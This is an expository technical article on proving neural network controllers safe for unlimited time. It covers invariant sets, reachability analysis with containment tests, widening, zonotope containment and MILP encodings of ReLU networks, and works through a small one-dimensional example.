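# Proving neural network controllers safe for unlimited time with invariant sets

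## What it takes to prove safety for unlimited time

A neural network controller steers a physical system, such as a car or a drone. At regular intervals, the network receives the measured state of the system and computes the next control input, which changes the state. Before using such a system where failure would be dangerous, engineers would like a mathematical proof that it never enters an unsafe state. Most verification tools can prove this only for a fixed number of steps. A proof for unlimited time can use an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe one, the system stays safe for as long as it runs. Most of the work is finding a suitable set and proving that it is invariant.

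### The loop and its reach sets

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. At step t, the plant has state x_t (a list of numbers such as position and speed), and the network π supplies the input u_t = π(x_t). A rule f gives the next state from the current state and input. Substituting the network's input into f produces the closed-loop map F(x) = f(x, π(x)), which depends only on the state, so the whole system becomes x_{t+1} = F(x_t). Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, call this arrangement a neural feedback loop. Other names for it are "neural network control system" and "neural feedback system" (*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, 2026).

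A safety question also requires a set X₀ of initial states and a set U of unsafe states, such as all states in which a car overlaps an obstacle. The reach set R_t is the set of all states the loop can be in at step t. It is defined by R_0 = X₀ and R_{t+1} = F(R_t), where F(R_t) is the set of all results of applying F to a state in R_t. The loop is safe at step t exactly when R_t and U have no state in common.

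Computing R_t exactly is infeasible for most systems with a neural network in the loop. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a simpler set, such as a box, that is guaranteed to contain R_t but may be larger. Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, state as a lemma that if the over-approximation avoids U, the true reach set does too. If the over-approximation intersects U, the overlap may contain only states the loop never visits, so the correct verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "unsafe".

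### Why a step-by-step proof runs out

Xiang and Johnson define safety over a given time interval, which is still the usual practice. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call a system safe if it avoids the unsafe states at steps 0 to T and reaches its goal at some step in that range. They compared six tools on 12 standard benchmark problems with horizons T between 10 and 50 steps. Even over these horizons, the problems are hard to verify. The specification holds in eight of the 12, and their own tool, CLIPPER, certified six of those. No tool certified the other two of the eight, a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps and a docking spacecraft with four over 40.

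A safety proof for 50 steps does not cover step 51. Computing more steps can extend the proof, but the bounds tend to loosen as the computation goes on. In the scheme that takes the least computation, the tool encloses the reach set in a box, bounds the image of the whole box, encloses that image in a new box, and repeats. Each new box contains corners that no trajectory visits, and the next step bounds the image of those corners too. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, call this build-up of error the wrapping effect.

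A loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees per step shows how quickly computed boxes can outgrow the true reach set. The true reach set of a square keeps its size forever, but enclosing the rotated set in the smallest upright box multiplies the width by √2 at every step. After 50 steps the box is 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as wide as the square. More generally, suppose that one step of the analysis turns a box of width r into one of width Lr + ε, where ε stands for the disturbances and the errors that do not scale with the box. If L exceeds 1, the width grows geometrically, even when the loop itself is stable. If L is below 1, the width settles towards ε/(1 − L), and a computed set may eventually fall inside an earlier one, which justifies stopping the analysis.

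Rotation also matters in practice. On a wheeled robot whose heading turns, CORA took 13 seconds and CLIPPER took 79. Akinwande and colleagues think the likely reason is that CLIPPER reports its reach sets as upright boxes, while CORA uses more flexible shapes.

Tools can reduce the wrapping effect by bounding several steps at once. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to bound T steps: run the one-step bound T times, or run it once on a computation that contains T copies of the loop. The second way tracks how later states depend on earlier ones and usually gives tighter sets, but it takes more computation. Either way, the bound covers only T steps. Harapanahalli and colleagues observe that the guarantees of finite-time methods do not readily extend to infinite time. Simulation has the same limitation because every simulated run has to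 end.

### The induction principle

The way out is to stop following the trajectory and look for one set S that meets three conditions:

1. X₀ ⊆ S: every initial state lies in S.
2. F(S) ⊆ S: from any state in S, the next state lies in S again.
3. S ∩ U = ∅: S contains no unsafe state.

These conditions imply safety for all time. The initial state x_0 lies in S by condition 1. If x_t lies in S, then x_{t+1} = F(x_t) also lies in S by condition 2, so by induction every x_t lies in S. By condition 3, no x_t is unsafe.

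Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, call a set with these three properties a safe positive invariant. They relate it to the inductive invariants that computer scientists use to prove that a program with a loop never reaches a bad state. None of the conditions can be dropped, since the whole state space satisfies the first two and the empty set satisfies the last two. It is hard to find a set that is large enough to contain X₀, small enough to avoid U, and shaped so that F maps it into itself. Such a set always exists if the loop is safe forever, because the union of all its reach sets qualifies, but that union may not have a shape that anyone can compute with.

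Only condition 2 involves time, and it concerns a single step from an arbitrary state of S, with no horizon. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, use this to prove safety for unlimited time with an existing network verifier. They treat the plant and controller as one network and use the verifier to prove that every input in a box produces an output in the same box.

The verifier still over-approximates F(S) by computing a set F̂(S) that contains it. If F̂(S) ⊆ S, then F(S) ⊆ S as well. Forward reachability would pass the enlarged set on to the next step, but the one-step check compares it with S and then discards it. The next step starts from S again, so error does not accumulate.

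For the check to succeed, the error of that single step must still fit into the gap between the true image and the edge of S. Suppose S = [0, 10] and its true image is [1, 9]. An analysis that overshoots by 0.5 at each end returns [0.5, 9.5], and the check succeeds. One that overshoots by 1.5 returns [−0.5, 10.5], and the check fails although S is invariant. A failed check, like an inconclusive reach set, is therefore not evidence of danger. Overshoot like this arises easily, for example in a crude method that Everett and colleagues describe. The method first bounds all the inputs the network could produce anywhere in the set and then applies the extreme inputs at every state, although the network would hardly ever produce both extremes at the same state.

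The three conditions prove only safety. The closed-loop system can stay inside S forever without settling or reaching a target, so proving convergence requires a separate argument.

### Four kinds of set

The literature uses similar names for sets that play different roles. Raković and Fontes (2017), in *Positive Invariance for Linear Sampled-data Systems*, list safe sets, positively invariant sets and control-invariant sets as separate notions. Accounting for disturbances adds another. In the table, w is a disturbance from a bounded set W.

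| Name | Condition on the set S | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | S is the complement of U | The safety requirement only |
| Invariant set | F(x) ∈ S for every x in S | The plant and the given network |
| Robust positively invariant set | F(x, w) ∈ S for every x in S and every w in W | The plant, the given network and the size of the disturbances |
| Control-invariant set | For every x in S, some admissible input u gives f(x, u) ∈ S | The plant and the admissible inputs, with no particular controller |

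A safe set can include states from which no controller can prevent a failure. For a train approaching the end of its track, the safe set contains every state in which the train has not yet passed the end, even if it is one metre short at full speed and no controller can stop it in time. Song and colleagues therefore distinguish the safe set, which is the complement of what they call the forbidden set, from the invariant set they search for inside it.

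Suppose the brakes can slow the train at a rate B. A train at speed v then needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. The states in which this distance fits into the remaining track form a control-invariant set, because braking always keeps the train inside it. *CESAR* (2023), a method for computing which actions a controller may safely take, uses a train of this kind and describes such a set as one in which the controller has some strategy for staying safe forever. A particular network may not follow that strategy. If it accelerates when the train has only just enough room to stop, the train leaves the set, so the set is not invariant for the closed loop of that network and the train. On wet rails, the brakes may deliver only 80 per cent of their full power, and a set that the loop never leaves at full power may then fail to be invariant. A robust positively invariant set is one that the loop,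 once inside, never leaves, even if the braking power changes at every step within the permitted range.

According to *Set Invariance and Constrained Control*, a controller can keep a system within its constraints for all time if and only if the state lies in a control-invariant set (a robust one, when there are disturbances). Any safe invariant set of a given network that uses only admissible inputs is also control-invariant. The converse does not hold, because control invariance shows only that some controller can keep the system in the set, not that this network does.

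For a loop with disturbances, F(S) means all the states that can follow a state in S under any permitted disturbance. With this definition, F(S) ⊆ S is already the robust condition, and the two-line proof applies without changes.

### What the proof rests on

The proof covers unlimited time, but only for a model of the machine. It applies to the real machine only if every difference between the two falls within the disturbances the proof allows. Over an unlimited run, even a tiny difference outside those disturbances has unlimited chances to cause harm.

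The first such gap is the plant model, including its treatment of time. A digital controller updates its input at sampling instants and holds it constant in between, while the plant keeps moving. Raković and Fontes stress that invariance from sample to sample does not by itself keep the trajectory within its constraints between samples. They propose a notion of invariance that lets the state leave S briefly between samples, provided that it violates no constraint and is back in S at the next sample. Song and colleagues instead bound how far the state can stray between samples, enlarge the invariant set by that amount, and require the enlarged set to avoid U. A proof can also depend on assumptions about the controller's timing. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) lists inductive reasoning over infinite time as a major advantage of its logic over many reachability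 methods, but its proof still depends on the assumption that the controller runs at least once in every period of a given length.

A proof of safety for unlimited time needs a hard bound on disturbances. Everett and colleagues allow noise from unknown distributions in both the sensors and the plant, but its range has to be finite and known. If Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise is added to the state, it can take any value, so no bounded set is guaranteed to contain the state. Even a small probability of failure at each step accumulates over time. An independent risk of one in a million per step gives a 63 per cent chance of failure within a million steps. Lechner and colleagues found the same problem in controllers whose weights are drawn at random, typically from Gaussian distributions, because there is nearly always some chance of an unsafe output. They reject every draw outside fixed intervals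 around the mean weights and prove safety for the draws that remain.

The easiest assumption to overlook is that arithmetic is exact. Proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that these rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce.

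Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give an example in which an arbitrarily small error causes a collision. A robot at distance p from an obstacle chooses a forward speed v ≥ 0 once per cycle of at most τ seconds, always such that p − τv ≥ 0. In exact arithmetic, the set p ≥ 0 is invariant and the robot never collides. But if the actual speed can differ from the chosen one by up to δ, a robot that chooses v = 0 at p = 0 can still move forward and hit the obstacle. Stopping earlier only delays the collision, because the error can recur in every cycle. Safety can be proved again if the robot may also reverse and the rule becomes p − τ(v + δ) ≥ 0. This approach treats rounding error as a bounded disturbance, and it can treat sensor and actuator errors the same way. Teuber and colleagues also found that an existing safety model for adaptive cruise control, proved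 safe in exact arithmetic, was not robust to errors in the controller's output, and they had to modify it.

### A running example

A loop with a single state variable is small enough to follow by hand and will serve as the running example. Its plant is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where x⁺ is the next state. Left alone, the plant moves away from zero by 20 per cent per step, and the disturbance w can push it a little further. The controller is a network with two hidden neurons,

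u = 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1),

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. For x below −1 both neurons give 0, and u = 1. Between −1 and 1 only the first is active, and u = 1 − (x + 1) = −x. Above 1 both are active, and u = 1 − (x + 1) + (x − 1) = −1. The network therefore computes −x limited to the range [−1, 1], like a controller that pushes back in proportion to the error until its motor reaches full power.

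Write g(x) = 1.2x + u for the next state without the disturbance. The three cases give

- g(x) = 1.2x + 1 for x ≤ −1,
- g(x) = 0.2x for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,
- g(x) = 1.2x − 1 for x ≥ 1.

The pieces meet at −1 and 1, and their slopes, 0.2 inside [−1, 1] and 1.2 outside, are all positive. The closed-loop map is therefore continuous and increasing for any fixed w, and an interval can be followed exactly by its two endpoints:

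F([a, b]) = [g(a) − 0.1, g(b) + 0.1].

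## Stopping forward reachability when a set is contained in earlier ones

A forward reachability tool computes one set of states per step, and these sets can together form an invariant set without a separate search. They do so once a new set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, because the loop can then reach no new states. A tool that checks for this after every step can stop with a proof that holds for unlimited time.

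### The algorithm and its proof

The procedure starts from the set X₀ of initial states, which must contain no unsafe state. It then repeats three steps for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

1. Compute a set X_{t+1} that contains F(X_t).
2. If X_{t+1} contains an unsafe state, stop with the verdict "inconclusive".
3. If X_{t+1} ⊆ X₀ ∪ X₁ ∪ … ∪ X_t, stop with the verdict "safe for unlimited time".

Suppose the containment test in step 3 succeeds for X_k, and let S be the union of X₀ to X_{k−1}. S contains every initial state and no unsafe one, so only F(S) ⊆ S remains to prove. Any state x in S lies in some X_i with i ≤ k − 1, and its successor F(x) lies in X_{i+1}. If i + 1 ≤ k − 1, then X_{i+1} is one of the sets that make up S. If i + 1 = k, then X_{i+1} is X_k, which is inside S because the test succeeded. F(x) is in S in both cases, so S is invariant.

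The proof holds however loose the sets are, as long as each set contains the image of every state in the previous set, including states that the loop never visits.

### A trap when bounding several steps at once

Some tools do not meet that requirement. To get tighter sets, they bound all k steps together, starting from X₀ each time. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) calls this "one-shot reachability". The resulting X_k contains F^k(X₀), the states the loop can reach from X₀ in exactly k steps, but it need not contain F(X_{k−1}). Finding X_k inside an earlier set X_j with j ≥ 1 therefore does not prove that later states stay within the sets already computed.

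For example, take the loop x⁺ = 2x, which starts at x = 1 and is unsafe above 10. Suppose the one-shot bounds are X₁ = [0, 5], which is loose, and X₂ = [4, 4], which is exact. Both bounds are correct, neither contains an unsafe state, and X₂ lies inside X₁, yet the trajectory 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 is unsafe at step 4. The state 4 belongs to X₁ only because that bound is loose, and no computed set contains its successor, 8. In a step-by-step analysis, X₂ would have to cover F([0, 5]) = [0, 10], so the containment test would rightly fail.

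Containment in X₀ itself does prove safety, even with one-shot bounds, provided that X₁ to X_{k−1} are safe too. If X_k ⊆ X₀, then F^k(X₀) ⊆ X₀, so each trajectory that starts in X₀ is back in X₀ after every k steps. The state at time mk + i, where 0 ≤ i < k, therefore lies in F^i(X₀), which X_i contains. This proves that the union of the true reach sets X₀, F(X₀), …, F^{k−1}(X₀) is invariant, but the union of the computed sets may not be.

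A tool can also restart its bounds from a later set X_j. It can then stop when a subsequent set is contained in X_j, as long as it has computed every bound since the restart from X_j. This helps with control loops that never return to their starting set, such as a car that starts far from its target speed, reaches it and then holds it.

### A safe loop on which the test never succeeds

The running example is such a loop. Following the two endpoints from X₀ = [3, 3.5] gives these sets:

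| Step | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.06 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 2.772 |
| 4 | 0.316 | 2.4264 |
| 5 | −0.0368 | 2.0117 |
| 6 | −0.1074 | 1.5140 |
| 7 | −0.1215 | 0.9168 |
| 8 | −0.1243 | 0.2834 |
| 9 | −0.1249 | 0.1567 |

The upper end falls at every step, so it never prevents containment. The lower end also falls. From step 4 on, it follows the rule a⁺ = 0.2a − 0.1, which has its fixed point at −0.125. Each step closes four fifths of the remaining gap, so the lower end approaches −0.125 but never reaches it. Every new set therefore extends slightly below all the earlier ones, and in exact arithmetic the containment test never succeeds. The loop is still safe if, for example, only states beyond ±4 are unsafe, because every set stays within [−0.125, 3.5].

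The test fails even though these sets are exact, and a slightly less precise analysis would succeed. The algorithm only requires X₈ to contain F(X₇), so the tool may move the lower end of X₈ from −0.1243 to −0.13. The next set is then [−0.126, 0.157], which lies inside the enlarged X₈, so the test succeeds and the union of the sets, [−0.13, 3.5], is invariant.

### Widening

Computer scientists call this trick widening. It comes from abstract interpretation, a theory from the 1970s for proving properties of programs by computing with sets of a fixed kind, such as intervals, instead of single values. According to *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (2026), the most common approach is to compute a growing sequence of candidate sets until one is inductive. This can take a long time. In an example from *Probabilistic Interval Analysis of Unreliable Programs* (2024), a program counts from 0 to 1,000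 and the analysis needs around 1,000 rounds. The analysis would never finish if the counter had no limit.

A widening operator combines the old set with the new one. The result must contain both sets, and any sequence built with the operator must stop growing after finitely many steps. The usual operator for intervals, described in *Understanding Formal Reasoning Failures in LLMs as Abstract Interpreters* (2025), replaces each bound that has moved outward with infinity and keeps the others.

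In the running example, this operator turns X₀ = [3, 3.5] and X₁ = [2.5, 3.3] into the half-line of all states up to 3.5. The loop maps that half-line into the states up to 3.3, so the test succeeds after one step. This proves that the state never exceeds 3.5. However, if states below −4 are unsafe, the verdict is "inconclusive" because the half-line contains them.

A milder method is to round every bound outward to the next multiple of 0.01 at each step. A bounded region contains only finitely many boxes with such bounds, so a sequence of boxes that stays in the region eventually repeats one, and the containment test then succeeds if it has not already. In the running example, rounding produces X₇ = [−0.13, 0.95] and X₈ = [−0.13, 0.29], and the analysis stops because X₈ lies inside X₇. The rounding adds up to 0.01 of width at each end per step. Where the loop magnifies differences, as this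 one does outside [−1, 1], the extra width also grows and may push a set into the unsafe region.

Widening thus gives up some precision so that the computation ends. *Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* notes that the sequence without widening, if it settles and each step is precise, gives the most precise invariant of the chosen kind, and that widening loses this property. Widening at only some of the steps does not guarantee that the computation ends. *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) gives an example in which a loop increments a variable and the analysis never settles, even though it applies an interval widening at every second step. In the running example, one small enlargement was enough because the loop contracts near zero.

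Widening is a heuristic, and no widening rule can find an invariant in every case where one exists. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (2026) proves that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a suitable polyhedral invariant exists, even for programs with linear updates. Widening is still safe to use, because a wrong guess can only delay or prevent a proof. *Pragmatics of Formally Verified Yet Efficient Static Analysis* (2024) describes a method that uses this fact, in which an untrusted program proposes the invariant and a formally verified procedure checks that it is inductive.

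### What the test costs

How much computation a containment test takes depends on how the tool describes its sets. With n state variables, checking whether one box lies inside another takes 2n comparisons. Template polyhedra, whose facet directions the user fixes in advance, also require little computation, since the tool only compares the offsets of matching facets.

Checking containment between general polyhedra requires optimization. If the tool describes both by their facets, it can solve one linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints and a linear objective) for each facet of the outer polyhedron to find how far the inner one extends in that direction. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2019), in *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems*, also write the whole test as a single linear program, and both versions are exact. But *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive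 Gaussian Sampling* (2026) notes that the problem becomes NP-hard if the outer polyhedron is given by its corners and the inner one by its facets. Converting between the two descriptions is impractical in high dimensions, because a box with n variables has 2n facets but 2ⁿ corners.

Many reachability tools use zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points c + Gβ, where c is its centre, the columns of the matrix G are its generators, and every entry of β lies between −1 and 1. Linear maps and sums of zonotopes are also zonotopes and are easy to compute, which suits step-by-step reachability. Testing whether one zonotope contains another is harder. Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, prove that no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A linear program can check whether a single point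 lies in a zonotope, but containment requires every corner of the inner zonotope to pass that check, and m generators can produce up to 2^m corners.

The difficulty shows up at moderate sizes. When Kulmburg and Althoff tested zonotopes with twice as many generators as dimensions, checking every corner already took 120 seconds in six dimensions. A method that converts the outer zonotope to facets failed above ten dimensions, where it would have needed about 800 GB of memory. Exact methods run in polynomial time if the dimension is fixed, but *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the exponent has to grow with the dimension, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. The paper also links containment to neural networks, since one zonotope sticks out of another exactly when a corresponding two-layer ReLU network without biases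 has a positive output for some input.

Sadraddini and Tedrake offer a faster test that may miss some containments. Let the inner zonotope have centre c₁ and generators G₁, and the outer one c₂ and G₂. The test looks for a matrix Γ and a vector d such that

G₁ = G₂Γ and c₁ − c₂ = G₂d,

where the absolute values in each row of Γ and d together add up to at most 1. A linear program can find them if they exist. Any point c₁ + G₁β of the inner zonotope then equals c₂ + G₂(Γβ + d), and every entry of Γβ + d lies between −1 and 1, so the point is in the outer zonotope.

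To see how much this test misses, Sadraddini and Tedrake generated over 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions. They compared the largest size at which the test accepted the inner zonotope with the largest size that fits. The accepted size was less than 1 per cent smaller in nearly 98 per cent of cases, and never more than 10 per cent smaller. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, later proved that the test overstates the size of the inner zonotope relative to the outer one by a factor of at most √m, where m is the number of generators of the inner zonotope. They also showed that the test is exact if the outer zonotope is a parallelotope, which is a box skewed by a linear map.

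These misses do little harm when the test is used to stop a reachability computation. If the test fails to detect a containment, the tool computes another step and tests again. Wrongly reporting a containment, however, would invalidate the proof. *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, proposes random methods that confirm containment only with a certain probability, which limits their use here. They can still save time by quickly ruling out containment.

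ReLU networks also allow exact reach sets, but these take more computation. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) uses hybrid zonotopes, in which some entries of β can only be −1 or 1. These binary variables record which neurons are active. Each step adds one per neuron, so a network with 12 neurons produces 60 after five steps. Ortiz and colleagues state that a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program with some integer variables, can check whether one hybrid zonotope contains another, but they do not write the program out. Because the number of binary variables keeps growing, each test is larger than the one before.

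An exact reach set can also be stored as a list of convex pieces. Zhang and Xu (2022) do this in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes* and warn that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and layers.

The containment test compares the new set with the union of the earlier ones, which can contain it even when no single earlier set does. Even with boxes, the interval [0, 2] lies in the union of [0, 1.2] and [1, 2] but in neither of them. Sadraddini and Tedrake encode the question of whether a set lies in at least one of several polyhedra, using one binary variable for each. A set that passes this test also lies in the union, but the test misses cases like the interval above. Deciding whether boxes jointly cover another box is hard in general, because it includes the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true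 for every assignment. Each variable corresponds to one dimension, with "false" as the lower half and "true" as the upper half, and each alternative in the formula corresponds to a box. A tool can miss fewer cases by splitting the new set into smaller pieces and testing each one.

### The first use on learned controllers

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) applied the containment test to neural network controllers. They present their method as the first to prove control loops with such controllers safe for unlimited time. Their controllers, which they call agents, learned by trial and error from rewards. Each agent's network has one output for each of a few actions, such as "brake" and "accelerate", and the agent takes the action with the largest output.

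Their tool represents each X_t as a finite union of template polyhedra. To compute the next set, it treats every polyhedron in X_t, every action and every case of the plant's dynamics separately. For each of these combinations and each template direction δ, it solves a MILP that maximizes δ · p over all next states p that meet four conditions:

- the current state x lies in the chosen polyhedron;
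- the network sees an observation of x, with any permitted measurement error;
- the network's largest output on this observation belongs to the chosen action;
- p follows from x under that action, with any permitted disturbance.

The maximum is the offset of the facet in direction δ, and the facets together form one polyhedron of X_{t+1}. The MILP represents the ReLU network exactly, with one integer variable per neuron. If the plant is non-linear, the tool divides the relevant states into small boxes, bounds the dynamics on each with interval arithmetic, and adds integer variables that select a box. With two actions and eight directions, each polyhedron requires up to 16 MILPs per step.

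The choice of directions determines whether a set can ever be contained in earlier ones. In the cruise-control problem, an agent drives a car behind another that moves at a constant 28 metres per second, and the state includes both cars' positions. Boxes bound the two positions separately, so they include states in which the rear car is as far forward as possible while the front car is as far back as possible, and the analysis reports a collision that cannot happen. Octagons also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables, including the distance between the cars, which avoids this false alarm. But they still bound the absolute positions. Because the front car advances 2.8 metres per step, each new octagon is further along the road than the last, and the containment test never succeeds.

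Bacci and colleagues solved this with a template that bounds only the distance between the cars, the difference in their speeds, the speed of the front car and the acceleration of the rear one. The template does not bound absolute position, so each set extends along the whole road, and a later set can fall inside an earlier one. Leaving out a direction has the same effect as widening its bounds to infinity before the analysis starts. This does not weaken the safety proof here, because safety depends only on the distance between the cars.

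The method was tested on three problems, with a limit of 300 seconds per agent. The averages in the table cover only the successful runs.

| Problem | Shape of the sets | Agents proved safe | Average steps | Average number of polyhedra | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 237 | 477 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 203 | 411 | 47 s |
| Cruise control, exact observations | Custom template | 20 of 22 | 467 | 610 | 171 s |
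| Cruise control, observation error up to 0.05 | Custom template | 5 of 22 | 226 | 337 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.001 s | Custom template | 4 of 6 | 27 | 18 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, steps of 0.02 s | Custom template | 3 of 6 | 100 | 125 | 174 s |

The test often takes many steps to succeed. On cruise control without observation error, it took 467 steps on average, or about 47 seconds of driving, compared with at most 50 steps in the benchmarks of Akinwande and colleagues. If an analysis's sets grow quickly, they would reach the unsafe region long before then.

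Observation errors reduced the number of proofs on cruise control from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues conclude that only a few agents stayed safe under the errors. Their procedure cannot show this, because it gives an inconclusive answer or runs out of time both for unsafe agents and for safe ones it fails to prove safe.

The printed starting conditions for cruise control allow the rear car to start 30 metres behind the front one and 8 metres per second faster. Braking at the stated 1 metre per second squared, the rear car would gain 32 metres on the front car before matching its speed, so no agent could avoid a collision. Presumably the experiments used different starting values.

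In the cart-pole problem, the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright on it. Boxes and octagons over all four state variables failed for every agent. The template that worked is an octagon over the pole's angle and its rate of change. It ignores the cart's position and speed. Bacci and colleagues also removed the benchmark's limits on the cart's position, so their proofs show that the pole never falls but don't limit how far the cart rolls.

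A simpler baseline method also aims to prove safety for unlimited time. It analyses the network on its own and computes, for each action, the ranges of observations in which the network might choose that action. These ranges then replace the network in the control loop. The baseline failed for every agent, either because its sets reached the unsafe region or because time ran out. A likely reason is that the ranges for different actions overlap, so the simplified controller may accelerate in states where the real network always brakes.

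Newer verifiers often still work with a fixed horizon. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial, computes forward reach sets by repeating a one-step bound, and mentions using them to verify safety over a finite horizon. Each set contains the image of the whole previous set, so the containment test would be valid there, and for boxes it would add very little computation. The algorithm in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) modifies a controller and returns it with a certificate that covers either T steps or unlimited time.

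## Checking that a candidate set maps into itself

Engineers can find a candidate invariant set S without forward reachability. They can guess a box around the target state, draw a polyhedron around many simulated runs, or reuse a set from an older controller. They then have to prove that F(S) ⊆ S. If S is a polyhedron, the proof requires one maximization per facet. Bounding each maximum is the hard part when F contains a neural network.

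### One maximization per facet

Write the candidate as S = {x : Hx ≤ b}. Each row h_i of the matrix H is the direction of one facet, and the number b_i fixes how far S extends in that direction. A state lies in S exactly when it satisfies all these inequalities, so S is invariant exactly when every facet i passes the test

max { h_i · F(x) : x ∈ S } + d_i ≤ b_i.

Here F is the closed-loop map without disturbances, and d_i is the furthest a disturbance can push the next state in direction h_i. If the disturbance changes state variable j by at most w̄_j in either direction, independently of the others, then d_i is the sum of |h_ij| w̄_j over all j. Other disturbances, such as a motor torque that may be 25 per cent off, enter the maximization as extra variables.

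Bacci and colleagues solved similar maximizations to find the offsets of each new reach set. Here the offsets already exist, so the tool only compares each maximum with b_i. It does not need the shape of F(S), which may be complicated, and it rarely needs the exact maximum, because an upper bound of at most b_i minus d_i is enough to pass the facet. If any state in S has a successor that can violate the inequality, S is not invariant, although a different candidate may still work.

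In the running example, the candidate S = [−4, 4] has two facets, x ≤ 4 and −x ≤ 4. Since g(4) = 4.8 − 1 = 3.8 and the disturbance shifts the result by at most 0.1 either way, the true image is [−3.9, 3.9], and S is invariant with a margin of 0.1 at each end. Checking the endpoints is enough here because F is increasing, which is not true of most loops. A general method has to prove that 1.2x + u + 0.1 is at most 4 over the whole interval. The other facet follows by symmetry.

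### Encoding the network exactly

If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLU neurons, a MILP can compute the exact maximum. Everything except the ReLU is already linear. Let a be the input of a neuron and z = ReLU(a) its output, and suppose that a always lies between −p and q, where p and q are positive. Four linear constraints and a binary variable t, which is 0 or 1, then describe the neuron:

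- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ a + p(1 − t)
- z ≤ qt

When t = 1, the neuron is active and the third constraint becomes z ≤ a, which together with the second gives z = a. When t = 0, the neuron is inactive and the fourth constraint forces z to be 0. This is called the big-M encoding because many versions use a large constant M in place of both p and q. The MILP for a facet combines these constraints with Hx ≤ b, the network's weights and the plant's equation. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) also covers plants that follow different linear rules in different regions, by adding binary variables that select the region.

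If p or q is too small, the proof may be wrong. On [−4, 4], the second neuron of the running example has the input x − 1, which ranges from −5 to 3, so it needs p = 5 and q = 3. Suppose someone sets both to 3 because the neuron's output never exceeds 3. Then neither value of t satisfies the constraints when x is below −2, and these states are excluded without any warning. The solver would report −1.5 as the lowest next state, although the true value is −3.9.

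Constants that are too large are safe but slow the solver down. A MILP solver starts with a relaxed problem in which t may take any value between 0 and 1. With the correct ranges for both neurons, the relaxed maximum is 3.9, and the facet passes immediately. With p = q = 100, the relaxed maximum is 52.4, so the solver has to branch, treating t = 0 and t = 1 as separate problems. Branching on the second neuron gives maxima of 0.3 and 3.9, so the facet still passes.

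Computing good ranges first therefore helps. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) lists interval arithmetic, zonotopes and linear programming as methods for this. Good ranges also show that some neurons are always active or always inactive on S, and those need no binary variable. The remaining k neurons allow up to 2^k combinations of active and inactive states. The solver can discard many combinations together when a relaxed maximum is low enough, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with k.

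The solver can often stop early because the check needs only an upper bound on the maximum. As it runs, it lowers this bound and raises the value of the best state found so far. It can stop with a proof once the upper bound is within the facet's limit, or with a counterexample once the best value exceeds that limit. If time runs out with an upper bound of 4.3 and a best value of 3.9, the facet x ≤ 4 remains undecided, but 4.3 is still a valid upper bound on x in the next state. A proof must use the upper bound even if the solver reports that it has finished, because solvers usually stop when the two values are close rather than equal.

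An early use of this encoding was for networks that imitate model predictive control. A predictive controller plans the best inputs for the next few steps, applies the first one and plans again. Its plans can account for constraints, but it has to solve an optimization problem at every step. A network trained to imitate it is faster, but small imitation errors invalidate the predictive controller's guarantee. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, restored a guarantee by bounding the network's outputs and the next state.

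Karg and Lucia's example has two state variables, which must stay within ±5, and one input, which must stay within ±1. They describe the plant as a double integrator, in which the input is an acceleration, but the printed matrix rotates the state by one radian per step, as a frictionless oscillator would. The network has a hidden layer of 10 neurons, to which they add two more that clip its output to the permitted range. The candidate set is a polygon with ten facets, which they compute from the predictive controller with a planning horizon of three steps. They solve the MILP for each facet and prove that the loop maps this polygon into itself, so the network meets the constraints for unlimited time.

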